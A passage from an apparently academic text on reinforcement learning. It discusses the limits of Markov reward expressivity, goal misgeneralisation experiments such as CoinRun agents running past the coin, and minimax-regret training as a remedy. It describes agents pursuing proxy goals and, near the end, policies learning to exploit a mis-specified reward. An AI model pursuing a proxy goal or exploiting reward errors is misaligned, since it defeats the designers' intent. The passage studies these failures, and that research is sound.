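The theorems also assume that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can express what the designer wants. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task, defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of paths. For each kind, they prove that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

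Suppose a cleaning robot always visits the kitchen and then the hall, and either mops or vacuums each room. The owner wants it to use each method once and doesn't care which room gets which. The state records only the room. Whatever rewards the owner chooses, the returns of the four plans satisfy

(mop kitchen, vacuum hall) + (vacuum kitchen, mop hall) = (mop both) + (vacuum both)

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If the two plans on the left earn the highest possible return, the two on the right must earn it as well. The owner can't even make both mixed plans merely better than both uniform ones, since the two sums would then differ. One of Abel and colleagues' own examples has the same structure. Another is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, when the state is the robot's position.

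Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A designer who knows the environment can check a particular task in polynomial time by solving linear inequalities in the policies' visit distributions. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

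The theorem limits which sets of acceptable policies a reward can describe more than which policies it can produce. An owner who would accept either mixed plan can choose one, such as mopping the kitchen and vacuuming the hall, and give a reward of 1 for each of those actions. The same approach works for any policy that picks one action in each state, except for its choices in states it never reaches. The limit matters when the designer can't name a good policy in advance and wants the learner to find whichever acceptable one is practical.

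*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these results concern rewards that are Markov in the environment's own state. If the state also records how the robot cleaned the kitchen, a reward of 1 in the hall for using the other method expresses the task exactly. For the grid, the state must include the robot's last direction. If the intention depends on the whole history, the number of states grows exponentially, as it does with late observations. A language model's state usually includes the whole history already, so a reward for the finished response can depend on everything in it.

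Another reply is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterises it. For the robot, one reward could count the rooms it mops and another the rooms it vacuums, and the owner could require a return of at least 1 from each. This works only because the policies are deterministic. A robot that tosses a coin in each room also averages one mopped room and one vacuumed room, but it uses both methods only half the time. The learner also has to meet two requirements instead of maximising one number, so the convergence theorems for a single reward do not directly apply.

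The gap closes without a new objective if the state includes everything about the past that the intention depends on, and if the designer can rank outcomes by their average reward.

### Policies that agree only in training

Even a reward that expresses the intention perfectly can only correct behaviour in situations that come up in training. In CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, an agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

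Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent stays competent in a new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. They showed it in three other tasks:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
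- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so the coin example needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program making random rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

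None of this contradicts a convergence theorem. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" have the same optimal policies on the training levels, so optimal behaviour there is consistent with either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general result, assuming that training may return any capable agent that is optimal on the training set. If two goals share their optimal policies throughout training but differ substantially elsewhere, the returned agent may pursue the wrong one. This shows that the failure is possible but not how likely it is, which depends on what the network learns most easily.

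Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied that tendency by training 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, then letting each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of which had never been its goals. Scores fitted for each agent, one per object, predicted which of two objects it reached more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training required that. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour, so a designer can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will follow. Agents trained on a second goal also kept some of their preference for the features of the first, so two agents with the same final reward can generalise differently because of what they learned earlier.

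Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they appeared.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

A designer who doesn't know which wrong goal the agent might learn also doesn't know which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding these levels automatically. It compares a true goal, such as going to the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as going to the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than a threshold C in true return. In all other training levels, every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal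 for the true goal.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds a policy within ε of the best average. If at most a share ε of the training levels is distinguishing, that policy may pursue the proxy on every level. It loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most ε. If a share q of deployment levels is distinguishing, its average loss in deployment is more than qC. For example, if ε = 0.01, C = 0.9 and every deployment level is distinguishing, the average loss can rise from at most 0.01 in training to more than 0.9 in deployment.

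The alternative is to minimise the worst-case expected regret. An adversary picks the levels on which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the policy trains on those. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is within ε of the best return under every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. This is because the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and has a worst-case regret of 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on average over any mix. If the policy can't see the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the bound grows accordingly.

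Using regret instead of low return matters because some levels may be impossible. An adversary that minimised return could keep choosing mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Those mazes have zero regret, since no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested ordinary and regret-based training in three grid worlds. They set the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying mix at zero or at values from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% to generalise correctly in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, 1% was enough for every regret-based method. The most advanced of these methods, which edited high-regret levels to create similar ones and used each level's best possible return, did well in all three worlds at every share tested above zero.

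Practical methods have to estimate the best possible return, and the estimate can be wrong. One estimate uses the highest return the agent has earned in a level. If the agent has never succeeded there, the level appears to have no regret, and the adversary passes over it when training on it would help most. In the world with keys and chests, where the agent rarely earned high returns on distinguishing levels by chance, the editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The search also can't select kinds of levels it can't generate, so when the mix contained no distinguishing levels, the editing method succeeded only when its edits could create them.

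The guarantee therefore needs an environment generator that can produce the situations where the candidate goals differ, a search that finds them, and a reward that is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is correct, but note that rewards may be wrong in rare cases. If the reward overrates some behaviour in an unusual level, a policy that doesn't exploit the mistake has high observed regret there, so the adversary will select that level, and training on it will teach the policy to exploit the mistake.
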